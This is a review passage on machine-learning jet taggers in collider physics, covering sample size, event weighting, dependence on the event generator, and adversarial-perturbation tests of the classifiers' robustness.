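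Reusing jets takes less computing than simulating new ones, so Vigl and colleagues also trained for many epochs on samples of 1,000 to a million jets. Repetition lowered the loss as much as enlarging the sample by a limited factor would have. Reaching a given loss this way took about ten times as much training computation as using new jets. Networks above a certain size began to overfit, and that size grew roughly as D^0.47, where D is the number of jets in the sample, so a sample 100 times larger allows a network about nine times larger before it overfits. With early stopping, all networks above that size reached about the same loss. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks that generate collisions, where larger networks overfitted sooner on small samples but did better with enough different events.

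ATLAS has trained taggers on much larger samples. According to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026), the experiment's earlier bottom-quark tagger had 12 million parameters and trained on 417 million jets. A new one with 86 million parameters trained on 7.7 billion jets, and its rejection was up to 1.8 times higher for charm jets and 1.4 times higher for light jets. *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* (2026) notes that these simulated events are not public, and that the public sample used for similar studies is about a hundred times smaller.

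Training on more simulated events reduces memorising, but the events come from the same simulator, so a larger sample may also let a network learn finer details of the simulator's physics, including wrong ones. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* reports that GN2 has about five times the light-jet rejection of its predecessor DL1r in simulation, but a larger difference between simulation and recorded data. GN2 also uses more detailed inputs, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sample size.

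### Artefacts of production

The number of jets in nature falls steeply with transverse momentum, p_T. A sample that followed this spectrum would consist almost entirely of low-momentum jets, so physicists generate collisions in slices of momentum or produce a larger share of energetic ones than occurs in nature. Each event carries a weight equal to the number of real events it represents. Coadou warns that training software often treats all events equally by default, so the physicist must supply the weights.

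In the ATLAS study of top tagging, the slices left unphysical bumps in the momentum spectrum of the background jets. The signal came from a different process and had an almost flat spectrum. A network could have learned that a jet whose momentum falls on a bump is probably background, which is true only in the simulation. ATLAS removed this clue by reweighting the background to match the signal's spectrum. For example, if a momentum bin holds 20,000 background jets and 5,000 signal jets, each background jet in it gets a weight of 0.25.

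In general, the weight is w(p_T) = p_S(p_T)/p_B(p_T), the ratio of the two momentum densities. Training with it changes the ratio that the network learns from p_S(x)/p_B(x) to

p_S(x) / [w(p_T) p_B(x)] = p_S(x | p_T) / p_B(x | p_T).

With these weights, signal and background jets have the same momentum spectrum, so momentum alone no longer separates them. It can still help in combination with other inputs, for instance because energetic jets contain more particles. The weights also remove any real difference between the spectra, but an analysis can use momentum separately.

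For its quark/gluon tagger, ATLAS flattened the spectrum in both momentum and angle to the beam. The simulated events covered the range unevenly, so ATLAS built three subsamples: 50 million jets from 20 to 160 GeV, 50 million from 160 to 1,300 GeV and 2.1 million from 1,300 to 2,000 GeV. It flattened each separately for quark and gluon jets so that the weights would not favour either type.

Flattening the momentum spectrum is suitable for training because the choice of spectrum there affects only the classifier's power. The prediction needs the physical weights because the efficiency depends on momentum, so the overall efficiency depends on the mix of momenta.

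Large differences in weight make a sample effectively smaller. The usual measure is the effective number of events, (Σw)²/Σw². A sample of 1,000 events with weight 1 and 10 events with weight 100 has an effective size of about 40. Memorising one heavy event lowers the training loss as much as memorising 100 light ones, so the network is likely to overfit the heavy events first.

Other artefacts can arise when signal and background come from different programs. If a physicist simulates the signal with AtlFast3 and the background with Geant4, a network could separate them partly by how each program spreads energy in the calorimeter. Reweighting the momentum would not remove this difference. One way to look for such differences is to simulate the same process with both programs and train a classifier to tell the samples apart, which Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe as a classifier two-sample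 test. An AUC clearly above 0.5 shows that the samples differ in a way a network could exploit, but not how much this would affect the measurement. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues also recommend splitting data along physical boundaries, for example training at some energies and testing at others, because a random split puts the same accidental correlations in both parts.

### Noise from small alternative samples

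Finite samples also affect estimates of the modelling uncertainty. Physicists usually simulate far fewer events with the second generator than with the first. The number of background events that pass a selection follows a binomial distribution, so for a small efficiency ε and N simulated events, the relative noise on the efficiency is about 1/√(Nε).

Suppose two generators predict exactly the same background rejection of 1,000, and the sample from the second has 100,000 background events. About 100 ± 10 of them pass. Even if the first sample were unlimited, the generators would typically appear to differ by up to about 10%. A physicist who treats a 10% difference as a two-point uncertainty assigns an uncertainty of 100 events to a background of 1,000, three times the random scatter in the data. Twenty such uncertainties, combined in quadrature, would come to 45%. Reducing the noise to 1%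 takes 10 million simulated background events.

Noise can also hide a real difference. If the generators truly differ by 10% and the noise is 10%, the measured difference is smaller than 5% in about a quarter of cases. A small two-point uncertainty from a small sample is therefore poor evidence that the generators agree.

Using the same events for both predictions removes most of this noise. To vary the scales in the parton shower, ATLAS reweights its Pythia events, so the random fluctuations largely cancel in the difference. For calibration changes, physicists can shift the energies in each event and reapply the selection. If four of 100 accepted events cross the threshold, the noise on the change is about two events, compared with 14 for two independent samples of the same size. Switching from the string model to the cluster model usually requires a new sample, so the noise is hardest to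 avoid for one of the least certain parts of the simulation.

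## Training on one event generator and testing on another

The checks in the previous section all use a single simulator, so they can't find physics that the simulator gets wrong. Physicists most often look for such errors by using a second event generator. For example, they might train a tagger on Pythia jets and apply it to Herwig jets. There are two ways to set up this comparison, and they measure different things.

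In a training swap, physicists train one network on each generator and apply all the networks to the same test sample. If a network trained on another generator separates the classes in that sample less well than the network trained on the matching one, the gap measures the separating power lost by training on the wrong simulation. In a test swap, physicists train one network and apply it to test samples from several generators. Any change in its efficiencies comes from differences in how the generators simulate the jets, and physicists use that change as a two-point uncertainty on the simulated efficiency.

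Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022), in *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging*, did both for quark and gluon jets. They trained ParticleNet-Lite, a network that links each particle in a jet to its nearest neighbours, on 400,000 jets each from Pythia, Sherpa and Herwig. Then they tested every network on all three generators, without detector simulation. The AUCs were:

| Test sample | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
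|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

Each row is a training generator and each column is a test generator. Changing the training generator moves the AUC by at most 0.029, while changing the test generator moves it by 0.053 to 0.096. The network trained on Herwig does better on Pythia jets than on Herwig jets. Quark and gluon jets are easier to tell apart in Pythia, whichever generator the network was trained on.

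### Swapping the training generator

A simple model of the parton shower explains how the training generator can matter so little. In this model, the number of gluons radiated inside a jet follows a Poisson distribution. Its mean is proportional to the strong coupling α_s and to a colour factor, which is 4/3 for a quark and 3 for a gluon. If the means are μ_q and μ_g, the likelihood ratio for a jet with n emissions is

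r(n) = (μ_q/μ_g)ⁿ exp(μ_g − μ_q).

Since μ_q is smaller than μ_g, the ratio falls as n grows, whatever the value of α_s. The ratios from two generators with different couplings therefore rank jets in the same order, and a network trained on either generator is optimal for both. The separation between the classes does depend on the coupling. The AUC is about 0.92 with means of 4 and 9, and about 0.89 with 20% less radiation, which lowers the means to 3.2 and 7.2. In this model, swapping the training generator would not lower the AUC, but swapping the test generator would change it by about 0.03.

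Physicists call it universality when networks trained on different generators learn the same function, up to a rescaling that leaves the order of the jets unchanged. Real generators differ in more than the amount of radiation, so universality can hold only approximately. Physicists have tested it on fast Higgs bosons that decay into two bottom quarks, using three shower models in Pythia and one in Herwig. Classifiers trained on the four simulations had AUCs within about 1% of one another when tested on the same sample. The AUC differed by almost 10% between Pythia and Herwig test samples. The pattern was the same for classifiers that used six hand-built quantities and for a network that used an image of the jet.

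In *Taming modeling uncertainties with Mass Unspecific Supervised Tagging*, Aguilar-Saavedra (2022) looked for the effect across a much wider range of jets. The tagger recognises jets with two, three or four dense cores over a wide range of masses and momenta, so a search can use it without knowing the new particle's properties. Its inputs are the jet's mass, transverse momentum and 17 N-subjettiness quantities. Aguilar-Saavedra trained one version on Pythia and one on Herwig, five times each to measure the random spread, and compared them on 18 benchmark signals. The training generator made no significant difference for jets with two cores. For three or four cores the difference was small, but it grew with jet momentum as the cores moved closer together.

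The network trained on Pythia was better at two-core jets in both test samples, and the one trained on Herwig was mostly better at four-core jets in both. If the small gaps between the networks came only from learning the wrong generator, the network trained on the same generator as the test sample would do better each time. Aguilar-Saavedra attributes the pattern to the training, which balances several kinds of signal in one loss and strikes a different balance for each generator. On this explanation, some of the gap comes from training one network for several tasks.

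Small gaps can also come from differences in training sample size. *Lund Plane to Bloch (LP2B) Encoding for Object and Polarization Tagging* (2026) compares training on Pythia with training on Herwig for a harder task, telling apart W bosons with different spin orientations. On Pythia jets, a simulated quantum circuit with 133 parameters reached an AUC of 0.640 after training on Pythia and 0.637 after training on Herwig. On Herwig jets, both versions reached 0.609. For LundNet, a network with about 390,000 parameters, the average gap was about 1%, but on Herwig jets the version trained on Pythia did slightly better than the one trained on Herwig (0.611 against 0.606). The Pythia training sample had twice as many jets, and the statistical uncertainty on the AUCs in this task was about 0.003. With gaps this small, the study can't separate the effect of the generator from that of sample size.

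The networks' internal representations also give some support to universality. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) analysed a ParticleNet-Lite trained on Pythia jets. The network condenses each jet into 64 numbers, and the five combinations of those numbers that vary most from jet to jet were enough to recover the full AUC of 0.902. The first three roughly track the number of particles, the spread of energy around the jet axis and how the particles share the momentum. On Herwig jets, the combinations found on Pythia jets worked about as well as before relative to the full network, although every AUC was lower.

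The agreement is still not exact, and the lost power can matter when the inputs are detailed. In the table above, the network trained on Pythia puts 19.6% of quark–gluon pairs from Herwig in the wrong order, compared with 16.7% for the network trained on Herwig, which is about 17% more mistakes. Butter and colleagues gave their networks the type of every particle as well as its momentum, and generators rely most on their hadronisation models for this kind of information.

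### Swapping the test sample

Changing the generator used for testing usually gives larger differences, even without a neural network. An earlier study of W boson taggers, cited by Aguilar-Saavedra, compared several simulation programs at a fixed background rejection of 10. Signal efficiency ranged from 0.40 to 0.56 for a network that reads jet images, and from 0.35 to 0.52 for a simple combination of jet mass and an N-subjettiness ratio. The simulated jets themselves differ between programs, so the performance of any tagger that separates signal from background well will also differ.

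The AUC can make the effect look harmless. Napolitano, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) trained three top taggers on Pythia jets and tested them on both Pythia and Herwig jets (*A compact, interrogable Tree Tensor Network Jet Tagger on Lund declustering trees*). Their own tagger, a network that follows the jet's branching history, has about 4,000 parameters, while the other two have more than 360,000 each.

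| Tagger | AUC, Pythia | AUC, Herwig | Rejection at 50% signal efficiency, Pythia | Same, Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree tensor network | 0.953 | 0.947 | 132 | 96 |
| LundNet | 0.957 | 0.947 | 187 | 125 |
| ParticleNet | 0.959 | 0.948 | 204 | 132 |

The AUC falls by about 1% or less, but the background rejection falls by 27% to 35%. The AUC changes less because it averages over all thresholds, including loose ones that no analysis would use, while the rejection depends on the few background jets that look most like top jets.

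Even the rejections in this table do not show how efficiencies change at a fixed threshold, because the physicist recalculates the threshold for each test sample to accept exactly half of the signal. A real analysis fixes the threshold in simulation and applies it to recorded data. In the earlier one-feature example, signal follows N(1, 1) and background N(−1, 1). Suppose that a second generator shifts both by 0.2. The two samples have the same AUC, 0.921, and the same rejection at every signal efficiency, but at a fixed threshold of 1 the signal efficiency rises from 50% to 58% and the background efficiency from 2.28% to 3.59%. If data with 100 signal and 10,000 background events followed the second generator, a physicist who relied on the first would report about 379 signal events. Napolitano and colleagues therefore say that a full assessment needs efficiencies at a fixed threshold. They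 also ask for every combination of training and test generator, several trainings of each network, and comparisons between networks of similar size.

Sahu and Ghosh (2023), in *ML-Based Top Taggers*, come closer to the quantity an analysis needs. They took the top jets from Pythia throughout and swapped only the background to Herwig, so the threshold stayed the same and the change in rejection is a direct error in the background efficiency. They did this because their rule for labelling top jets depends on the generator's record of intermediate particles, which differs between the two programs. They compared taggers that read only calorimeter towers, the cells in which the detector measures energy, with taggers that also use tracks, which have much finer resolution and reveal electric charge. They passed all jets through Delphes. The rejections at 50% signal efficiency were:

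| Tagger | Pythia background | Herwig background | Change in accepted background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision tree on hand-built quantities, towers | 467 | 398 | +17% |
| Graph network, towers | 444 | 341 | +30% |
| Boosted decision tree on hand-built quantities, tracks | 579 | 610 | −5% |
| Graph network, towers and tracks | 1,322 | 789 | +68% |
| Graph network score combined with hand-built quantities | 1,736 | 1,666 | +4% |

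Adding tracks triples the graph network's rejection in Pythia and more than doubles its sensitivity to the generator. Sahu and Ghosh explain that tracks preserve fine details that differ between the generators, whereas coarse towers blur them. Even so, the network's rejection with tracks is more than twice its rejection without them in both generators.

The last row suggests that combining a network's score with hand-built quantities can stabilise the final decision, because the decision then depends only partly on the score. However, with 200,000 background jets in a test sample, a rejection of 1,736 leaves about 115 accepted jets, a number that fluctuates by about 9%. A difference of 4% is well within that noise, so the true generator dependence could be several times larger.

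### Six top taggers at ATLAS

*Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* is the most complete comparison of this kind. ATLAS trained six taggers on Pythia jets passed through a Geant4 simulation of its detector, then estimated how much errors in the simulation could change each tagger's rejection. Five taggers take the jet's constituents as input, and the sixth takes the 15 hand-built quantities.

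| Tagger | How it reads a jet | Rejection at 50% signal efficiency | Rejection at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | as an image | 18 | 4.6 |
| Energy flow network | sums over constituents, weighted by transverse momentum | 24 | 5.7 |
| Baseline network | 15 hand-built quantities | 47 | 10.4 |
| Dense network | a plain list of constituents | 73 | 12.5 |
| Particle flow network | sums over constituents, without the weighting | 93 | 14.6 |
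| ParticleNet | a graph linking neighbouring constituents | 156 | 20.6 |

Access to the constituents did not always produce a better tagger. The energy flow network's weighting makes it nearly insensitive to particles with low momentum, so it loses useful information. ResNet 50 had done well in earlier studies with simplified detectors, but ATLAS suggests that its square pixels fit badly with the uneven cells of the real calorimeter, a mismatch that a study with Delphes could not have found.

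ATLAS estimated the uncertainties by applying each trained network, unchanged, to altered jets. For detector errors, it altered the jets' constituents within the accuracy of separate measurements. It removed some tracks to cover errors in how often the detector misses a track or records a false one, and shifted the momenta of others to cover tracker misalignment. It also shifted and smeared the energies of the calorimeter clusters and smeared their directions. For each change, ATLAS recalculated the rejection and took the difference as an uncertainty.

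ATLAS needed new simulations to estimate the effect of errors in the simulated physics. For the background, it compared two Herwig samples that differ only in the shower model, and two Sherpa samples that differ only in the hadronisation model. For the signal, it compared top-quark samples with the same hard scattering, but with showering and hadronisation done by Pythia in one and Herwig in the other. These signal samples contain no background, so ATLAS found the threshold that accepts half the top jets in each, applied both thresholds to the same background jets and took the difference in background rejection. It then added these differences and the effects of scale variations in quadrature.

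Theory uncertainties exceeded detector uncertainties for every tagger. In most momentum ranges, the largest single contribution came from the shower and hadronisation of the top jets. Among the taggers that read constituents, those with higher rejection had larger uncertainties, and ParticleNet's were much larger than the energy flow network's. ResNet 50 was an exception, with the lowest rejection and large uncertainties, so only four taggers support this correlation. The correlation may be partly unavoidable, because a higher rejection means selecting jets further out in the tail, where relative errors grow.

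ATLAS checked the method against recorded data only for the baseline tagger, comparing the estimated uncertainty on its signal efficiency with a measured scale factor for jets between 350 and 1,000 GeV. The estimate covered the measured deviation in every momentum range, which supports the method for signal jets and hand-built inputs. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* adds that the tagger always accepted a smaller fraction of top jets in recorded data than in simulation. ATLAS did not make the same check for ParticleNet, whose estimated uncertainties are larger and whose inputs are much harder to simulate correctly. It warns that the most powerful taggers could lose some of their advantage in recorded data. A scale factor would then correct the predicted efficiency but could not restore the lost separation between signal and background.

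### Separation against generator dependence

Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, mapped this trade-off for many more networks. They trained the networks on Pythia jets and measured resilience as the percentage difference between the AUCs on Pythia and Herwig. A tagger is on the Pareto frontier if no other tagger has both a higher AUC and a smaller difference. Large networks such as the Particle Transformer had the highest AUCs and the lowest resilience, while simple networks and hand-built quantities had lower AUCs but were more resilient. They also tried to beat the frontier by training small networks to imitate a large one's scores. Many of the small networks improved, but none went beyond the frontier.

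Resilience in this sense is measured by changing the test sample, so it reflects both the network's behaviour and the difference between the jets. A tagger that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 on every sample and therefore perfect resilience. Napolitano and colleagues' three quark–gluon taggers lost between 9.0% and 10.1% of their AUC when tested on Herwig instead of Pythia, and the best one on Pythia lost the most. All three had AUCs of about 0.81 on Herwig, so the larger networks lost the advantage they had on Pythia but did no worse than the small one.

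A more direct test is to check how changing the generator affects a measurement. Gambhir and colleagues mixed quark and gluon jets in known proportions and used two networks, one large and one small, to estimate the quark fraction κ. They chose the κ that maximises the product over all jets of κ r(x) + (1 − κ), where r is the quark-to-gluon likelihood ratio computed from the network's score. When the true fraction was 0.50, the large network gave 0.490 ± 0.005 on Pythia jets. On Herwig jets, which stood in for recorded data, it gave 0.296 ± 0.007 and the small network gave 0.336 ± 0.016. Both Herwig estimates are far too low, though the error is somewhat smaller for the small network, which is the less accurate classifier.

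Gambhir and colleagues then corrected for the generator difference by reweighting, with a further network trained to tell Pythia from Herwig:

| True quark fraction | Large network, corrected | Small network, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.529 ± 0.006 | 0.478 ± 0.017 |
| 0.25 | 0.305 ± 0.006 | 0.268 ± 0.013 |

They call the large network biased and the small one unbiased because only the small network's results agree with the truth within two standard errors. At a true fraction of 0.50, however, the remaining errors are similar, 0.029 for the large network and 0.022 for the small one, and the small network meets this criterion mainly because its statistical uncertainty is almost three times as large. The case for the small network is stronger at 0.25, where its error is 0.018 and the large network's is 0.055.

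Physicists can also give up some separation to make a classifier less dependent on the generator. Lund plane taggers represent a jet as a map of its emissions by angle and relative transverse momentum k_t. A cut on k_t removes the softest emissions, where the hadronisation model matters most. *Quarks and gluons in the Lund plane* (2021) reports that raising the cut lowers performance and raises resilience. Napolitano and colleagues found that a cut at about 0.14 GeV lowered the AUC by at most 0.003. A cut at about 2.7 GeV narrowed the gap between the generators but reduced separation more.

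A more powerful network does not always depend more on the generator. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* reports how much the efficiencies of GN2 and DL1d, a simpler bottom-quark tagger, changed when ATLAS replaced the shower generator with Herwig and, separately, the whole generator with Sherpa. The changes were about the same for both taggers. GN2 gains much of its power from the long lifetime of bottom hadrons, which does not change with the shower model. This may explain why GN2 differs from top and quark/gluon taggers in this respect.

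### When nature lies outside the range

All of these experiments use one generator as a stand-in for nature, but nature need not lie between any two generators. In the results of Butter and colleagues, a network trained on Pythia has an AUC of 0.900 on Pythia, 0.856 on Sherpa and 0.804 on Herwig. If physicists had only Pythia and Sherpa, they might expect the AUC on real jets to be within about 0.04 of the Pythia value. If nature behaved like Herwig, the AUC would instead drop by about 0.10, more than twice as much. Knowing the type of hadronisation model would not have helped them predict this, because Sherpa and Herwig both use cluster hadronisation, yet the AUC on Sherpa is about halfway between the other two.

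Agreement between generators evidently does not guarantee agreement with data, and GN2 may be a real example. It is no more sensitive than DL1d to a change of generator but, as noted earlier, differs more between simulation and recorded data than DL1r does. The two comparisons are with different older taggers, and errors in the simulated detector may account for some of the difference from data.

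Swapping the training generator also cannot reveal an error that all the generators share. If they all omit some real difference between quark and gluon jets, no network will learn to use it, and the networks' results will agree even though all of them perform worse than the best possible tagger. Aguilar-Saavedra accepts that simulation alone cannot show whether any generator describes jet substructure well enough, and suggests using measurements of W boson jets to improve the simulation of jets with more cores.

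Cosmologists face a similar problem with simulated universes. The CAMELS project has run thousands of simulations with different average densities of matter, using several programs. Two of them, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, use different models of how exploding stars and black holes drive gas out of galaxies. A network trained to estimate the density of matter from the properties of IllustrisTNG galaxies can work well on new galaxies from the same program but give wrong answers for SIMBA galaxies. This failure is harder to correct than in particle physics, where physicists can often measure a tagger's efficiency in a control region. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, so they cannot check the network on real galaxies that formed at a different density.

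## Testing classifiers with small shifts of their inputs

Comparing two generators tests a classifier only against the differences between those two programs. Physicists can also compute which small changes to the inputs of simulated events would damage a particular classifier most, then check whether those changes would be visible in the usual comparison plots. Computer scientists, who found that tiny changes to a picture can make a network misidentify it, call such changes adversarial perturbations and a procedure for finding them an attack. Adversary networks, despite the similar name, try to infer an unwanted quantity from a classifier's score so that training can remove that information from the score.

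### How small shifts add up

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss:

x′ = x + ε sign(∂L/∂x),

where L is the loss for the event x with its true label. For small ε, the loss rises by about ε Σ |∂L/∂x_i|. Every input adds to this sum, so many tiny shifts can have a large effect together.

Suppose a tagger reads 200 independent inputs, each with unit variance and a mean of 0 for background and 0.2 for signal. The best score is the sum of the inputs divided by √200, which has unit variance and a mean of 0 for background and 2.83 for signal. A threshold at 2.83 accepts half the signal. If the mean of every signal input is 0.05 lower in nature than in the simulation, the mean score falls by 0.05 × √200 = 0.71 and the signal efficiency drops to 24%. In a sample of 1,000 signal jets, the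 mean of each input has a random scatter of 0.03, so a plot of any one input would not clearly show the error. If each input were wrong by 0.05 in a random direction, the errors would mostly cancel, and the mean score would typically change by 0.05 and the efficiency by about two percentage points.

In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) introduced such attacks as a test for jet taggers. They imagined a demon that alters jets before anyone observes them, to confuse a network as much as possible while remaining hard to notice. They simulated jets from Z bosons and ordinary jets with Delphes and trained two taggers. One used four quantities that describe the whole jet, including its mass, and reached an AUC of 0.79. The other used the momentum and direction of up to 64 constituents and reached 0.88. They then trained a third network to shift the constituents slightly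 so that signal jets resembled background, with penalties for changing the mass, transverse momentum or score of background jets.

Nachman and Shimmin then treated the shifted events as if they were recorded data. In a control region, the distributions of score, momentum and mass agreed with the unshifted simulation within statistical scatter. But at the planned threshold, the expected significance of a discovery was about 25% lower for the constituent tagger and 15% lower for the tagger that uses four quantities. When they stopped training the constituent tagger early, once it matched the simpler one's performance, the shifts had almost no effect on it. They suspect that the constituent tagger's additional separating power comes from fine details that small shifts easily disturb.

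### Shifts within the measurement uncertainty

An unrestricted attack can produce events that no detector would record, such as jets with negative energies. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, therefore make large shifts costly. For each event, their algorithm minimises

(1/N) Σ (Δ_i/σ_i)² + (s − g)²,

where Δ_i is the shift of input i, σ_i is its measurement uncertainty, N is the number of inputs, s is the network's score for the class it originally chose, and g is the score the attack aims for, usually 0. If a small shift is enough to change the classification, the minimum lies at that shift. Otherwise the classification stays as it was.

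They applied this to seven events recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, and classified as tau neutrinos. With an uncertainty of 10% on each light signal, the attack changed the classification of one event. The other six changed only when the assumed uncertainty was close to 100%, which measurements exclude. In simulation, electron neutrinos that the network had misclassified as tau neutrinos also changed class easily, and the original analysis had expected about half a background event among the seven. In this case the test gives information about individual recorded events, whose true labels nobody knows.

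MiniFool needs a realistic uncertainty for every input, and these are often unknown. For DeepJet, a CMS bottom-quark tagger with more than 600 inputs, the study used a single scale for all of them. The AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.887 at a scale of 0.0003, but according to the study this scale has no physical interpretation. MiniFool can also shift an input in the same direction in every event, which would be visible in a histogram of that input.

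Flek, Jung and colleagues (2026) address this second weakness with a new attack in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*. The attack keeps the trained network fixed and has four steps.

1. Set an uncertainty for each input, σ_i = f_i |x_i|. The fraction f_i is 2% for transverse momentum, 0.1% for angles and 0.5% for impact parameters, which measure how far a track passes from the collision point. Electric charge does not change. No shift may exceed 3σ_i, so a jet with a transverse momentum of 100 GeV can move by at most 6 GeV.
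2. Define the quantity that the attack will increase:

   L_attack = L − 0.5 χ² − 0.5 ⟨z²⟩.

Here L is the network's loss, χ² measures how much the histogram of each input has changed, and ⟨z²⟩ is the average squared shift in units of σ_i. The last term keeps shifts small, and the χ² term penalises moving many events the same way. Together they favour shifts centred on zero.
3. Move each input a small step in the direction that raises L_attack. Multiply the step by exp(−z²/2) so that steps shrink as the shift grows. Move any input outside its allowed range back to the nearest edge, and repeat. The top-quark test used 20 steps.
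4. Check that the histograms and the linear correlations between inputs have not visibly changed. Then train a separate classifier to tell shifted events from original ones. Its AUC should be close to 0.5.

The original network then classifies the shifted events, and the test measures how much its performance changes. A histogram can stay the same while the network does worse, because only events near the threshold easily change class. Lowering the momentum of an event just above the threshold may move it to the wrong side, and raising the momentum of an event far above the threshold then restores the histogram without changing any decision. Flek and colleagues found that the misclassified events lay mostly near the threshold and that 2–3% of all events changed class.

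### Results for three networks

Flek and colleagues tested three networks on events simulated with Pythia and Delphes. A small, fully connected network separated events with a top-quark pair from events with two W bosons, using 12 quantities such as jet and lepton momenta. A graph network separated quark jets from gluon jets, using up to 50 tracks per jet. A transformer, which relates every track to every other, classified events by whether the missing transverse energy, the momentum imbalance left by undetected neutrinos, exceeded 60 GeV. For each task they also made a selection with a few fixed cuts and measured the network's signal efficiency at the same background rejection as the cuts.

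| Task | Network parameters | Signal efficiency, original events | Efficiency lost on shifted events | AUC, original and shifted | Efficiency lost by simple cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top pairs against W pairs | 7,000 | 0.600 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.842, 0.815 | 0.000 ± 0.004 |
| Quark against gluon jets | 100,000 | 0.794 | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.704, 0.692 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| Missing energy above 60 GeV | 400,000 | 0.490 | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.668, 0.658 | 0.004 ± 0.003 |

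In the top-quark test, the separate classifier had an AUC of 0.495 ± 0.002, so it could not tell shifted signal events from original ones. This limits how much the samples can differ but does not show that they are identical. For example, if the shifts lower the fraction of signal events above a fixed threshold from 60% to 58%, that threshold alone separates original from shifted events with an AUC of (1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.51. A separate classifier could easily miss such a small difference.

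The simple cuts lost nothing in the top-quark test, but in the quark/gluon test their loss was too close to the network's to distinguish the two clearly. The comparison also favours the cuts, because Flek and colleagues computed the shifts to mislead the network. An attack on the cuts would target events near the cut values.

The smallest network lost the most efficiency. Flek and colleagues suggest that it relies on a few dominant quantities, while the larger networks combine information from many tracks, so small shifts partly average out. But the three networks also differ in their tasks, inputs and allowed shifts, so the tests cannot isolate the effect of size. Other results suggest the opposite. Nachman and Shimmin found that the tagger with more detailed inputs was more vulnerable, and among the constituent-based taggers at ATLAS, the strongest had the largest uncertainties.

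Retraining on a mixture of original and shifted events largely removed the effect. The retrained top-quark network had an efficiency of 0.603 on original events and 0.614 on shifted ones. On original events, the graph network improved from 0.794 to 0.806, while the transformer fell from 0.490 to 0.480. These tests used shifts computed for the original networks, so a new attack on the retrained networks might still succeed.

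Flek and colleagues also repeated the top-quark test with a different attack, which minimises the size of the shifts needed to push events across the threshold. The efficiency loss was 0.028 instead of 0.020. No attack is certain to find the worst possible shift, so the largest possible loss may be larger than the measured one.

### Constraining the sample instead of each event

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, take a different approach with CONSERVAttack. It constrains the statistical properties of the whole sample and sets no limit based on measurement uncertainty for individual events. For each input, the attack tries several shift sizes in the direction that raises the loss and computes

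α D_JS + β Δ_F

for each. D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the original and shifted histograms, which is 0 if they are identical. Δ_F is the relative change in the matrix of linear correlations between inputs, and α and β are adjustable weights. The attack keeps the shift with the smallest total, or leaves the input alone if every option would change the sample too much. It repeats the process ten times.

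The attack changed the network's decision for an average of 89% of simulated events in a task with 30 inputs that separated Higgs bosons from background. In a jet-tagging task with 87 inputs, which compared events with top-quark pairs and W pairs, it changed the decision for 67.5%. The histograms changed only slightly. Both percentages are far higher than the 2–3% that Flek and colleagues found, probably because individual events can move much further.

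A separate classifier could recognise many of these shifted events, unlike those in the study by Flek and colleagues. After Bechtle and colleagues removed the events it identified, the fraction of misleading events in the Higgs task fell to between 5% and 8%. The attack can pass the usual checks of histograms and linear correlations, but a classifier trained to compare the two samples in all their inputs would reveal it.

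Bechtle and colleagues also considered errors outside the control region. They divided the Higgs events by reconstructed mass, constrained the shifts only in the low-mass control region, which is mostly background, and allowed arbitrary shifts elsewhere. Nearly all events outside the control region changed class, as did almost 80% of all events. This is unsurprising because the shifts there had no limit, but it shows that a physicist cannot use good agreement in a control region to judge the simulation in another region without assuming that errors in the two are related.

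### Training on shifted events

If small shifts harm a tagger, physicists can include them in its training. Stein, Coubez and colleagues did this in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (2022) for a tagger that separates bottom, charm and light jets, using 184 inputs and 11.5 million simulated jets. They scaled each input to unit variance, then applied the fast gradient sign method. At ε = 0.05, with no input moving by more than 25% of its value, the input histograms stayed within the 10–20% disagreement typical between simulation and recorded data, but the AUC for bottom against light jets fell from 0.946 to 0.883. At a light-jet efficiency of 1%, the bottom-jet efficiency fell from 73% to 60%, which would correspond to a scale factor of 0.82.

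With more training, the tagger improved on original jets but got worse on shifted ones. Stein and colleagues therefore trained a second version adversarially, shifting every batch of jets with ε = 0.01 against the network's current state. On original jets, the two versions had the same AUC for separating bottom from light jets. For separating charm from light jets, shifting the inputs lowered performance by 21% for the ordinary tagger and 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. These shifts were computed separately for each version, which is a stricter test than reusing those computed for the ordinary tagger.

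The attack on the ordinary tagger tended to shift the inputs of light jets towards the displaced tracks typical of bottom jets, and those of bottom jets away from them. After adversarial training, the shifts had no clear preferred direction. Stein (2023), in *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, examined the loss around a single jet by varying its transverse momentum and its angle to the beam. Ordinary training generally gave a lower loss, but adversarial training gave a flatter one, so small errors in these two inputs mattered less.

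*Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS* (Stein, 2022) reports results for DeepJet with 613 inputs. On simulated jets, adversarial training lowered the AUC for bottom against light jets only from 0.963 to 0.960. On shifted jets, the AUC was 0.926 with adversarial training and 0.886 without it. CMS then compared the score distributions in simulation and recorded collisions, using three scores in each of three selections, rich in light, charm and bottom jets respectively. Adversarial training improved the agreement in seven of the nine cases, before any scale factors were applied.

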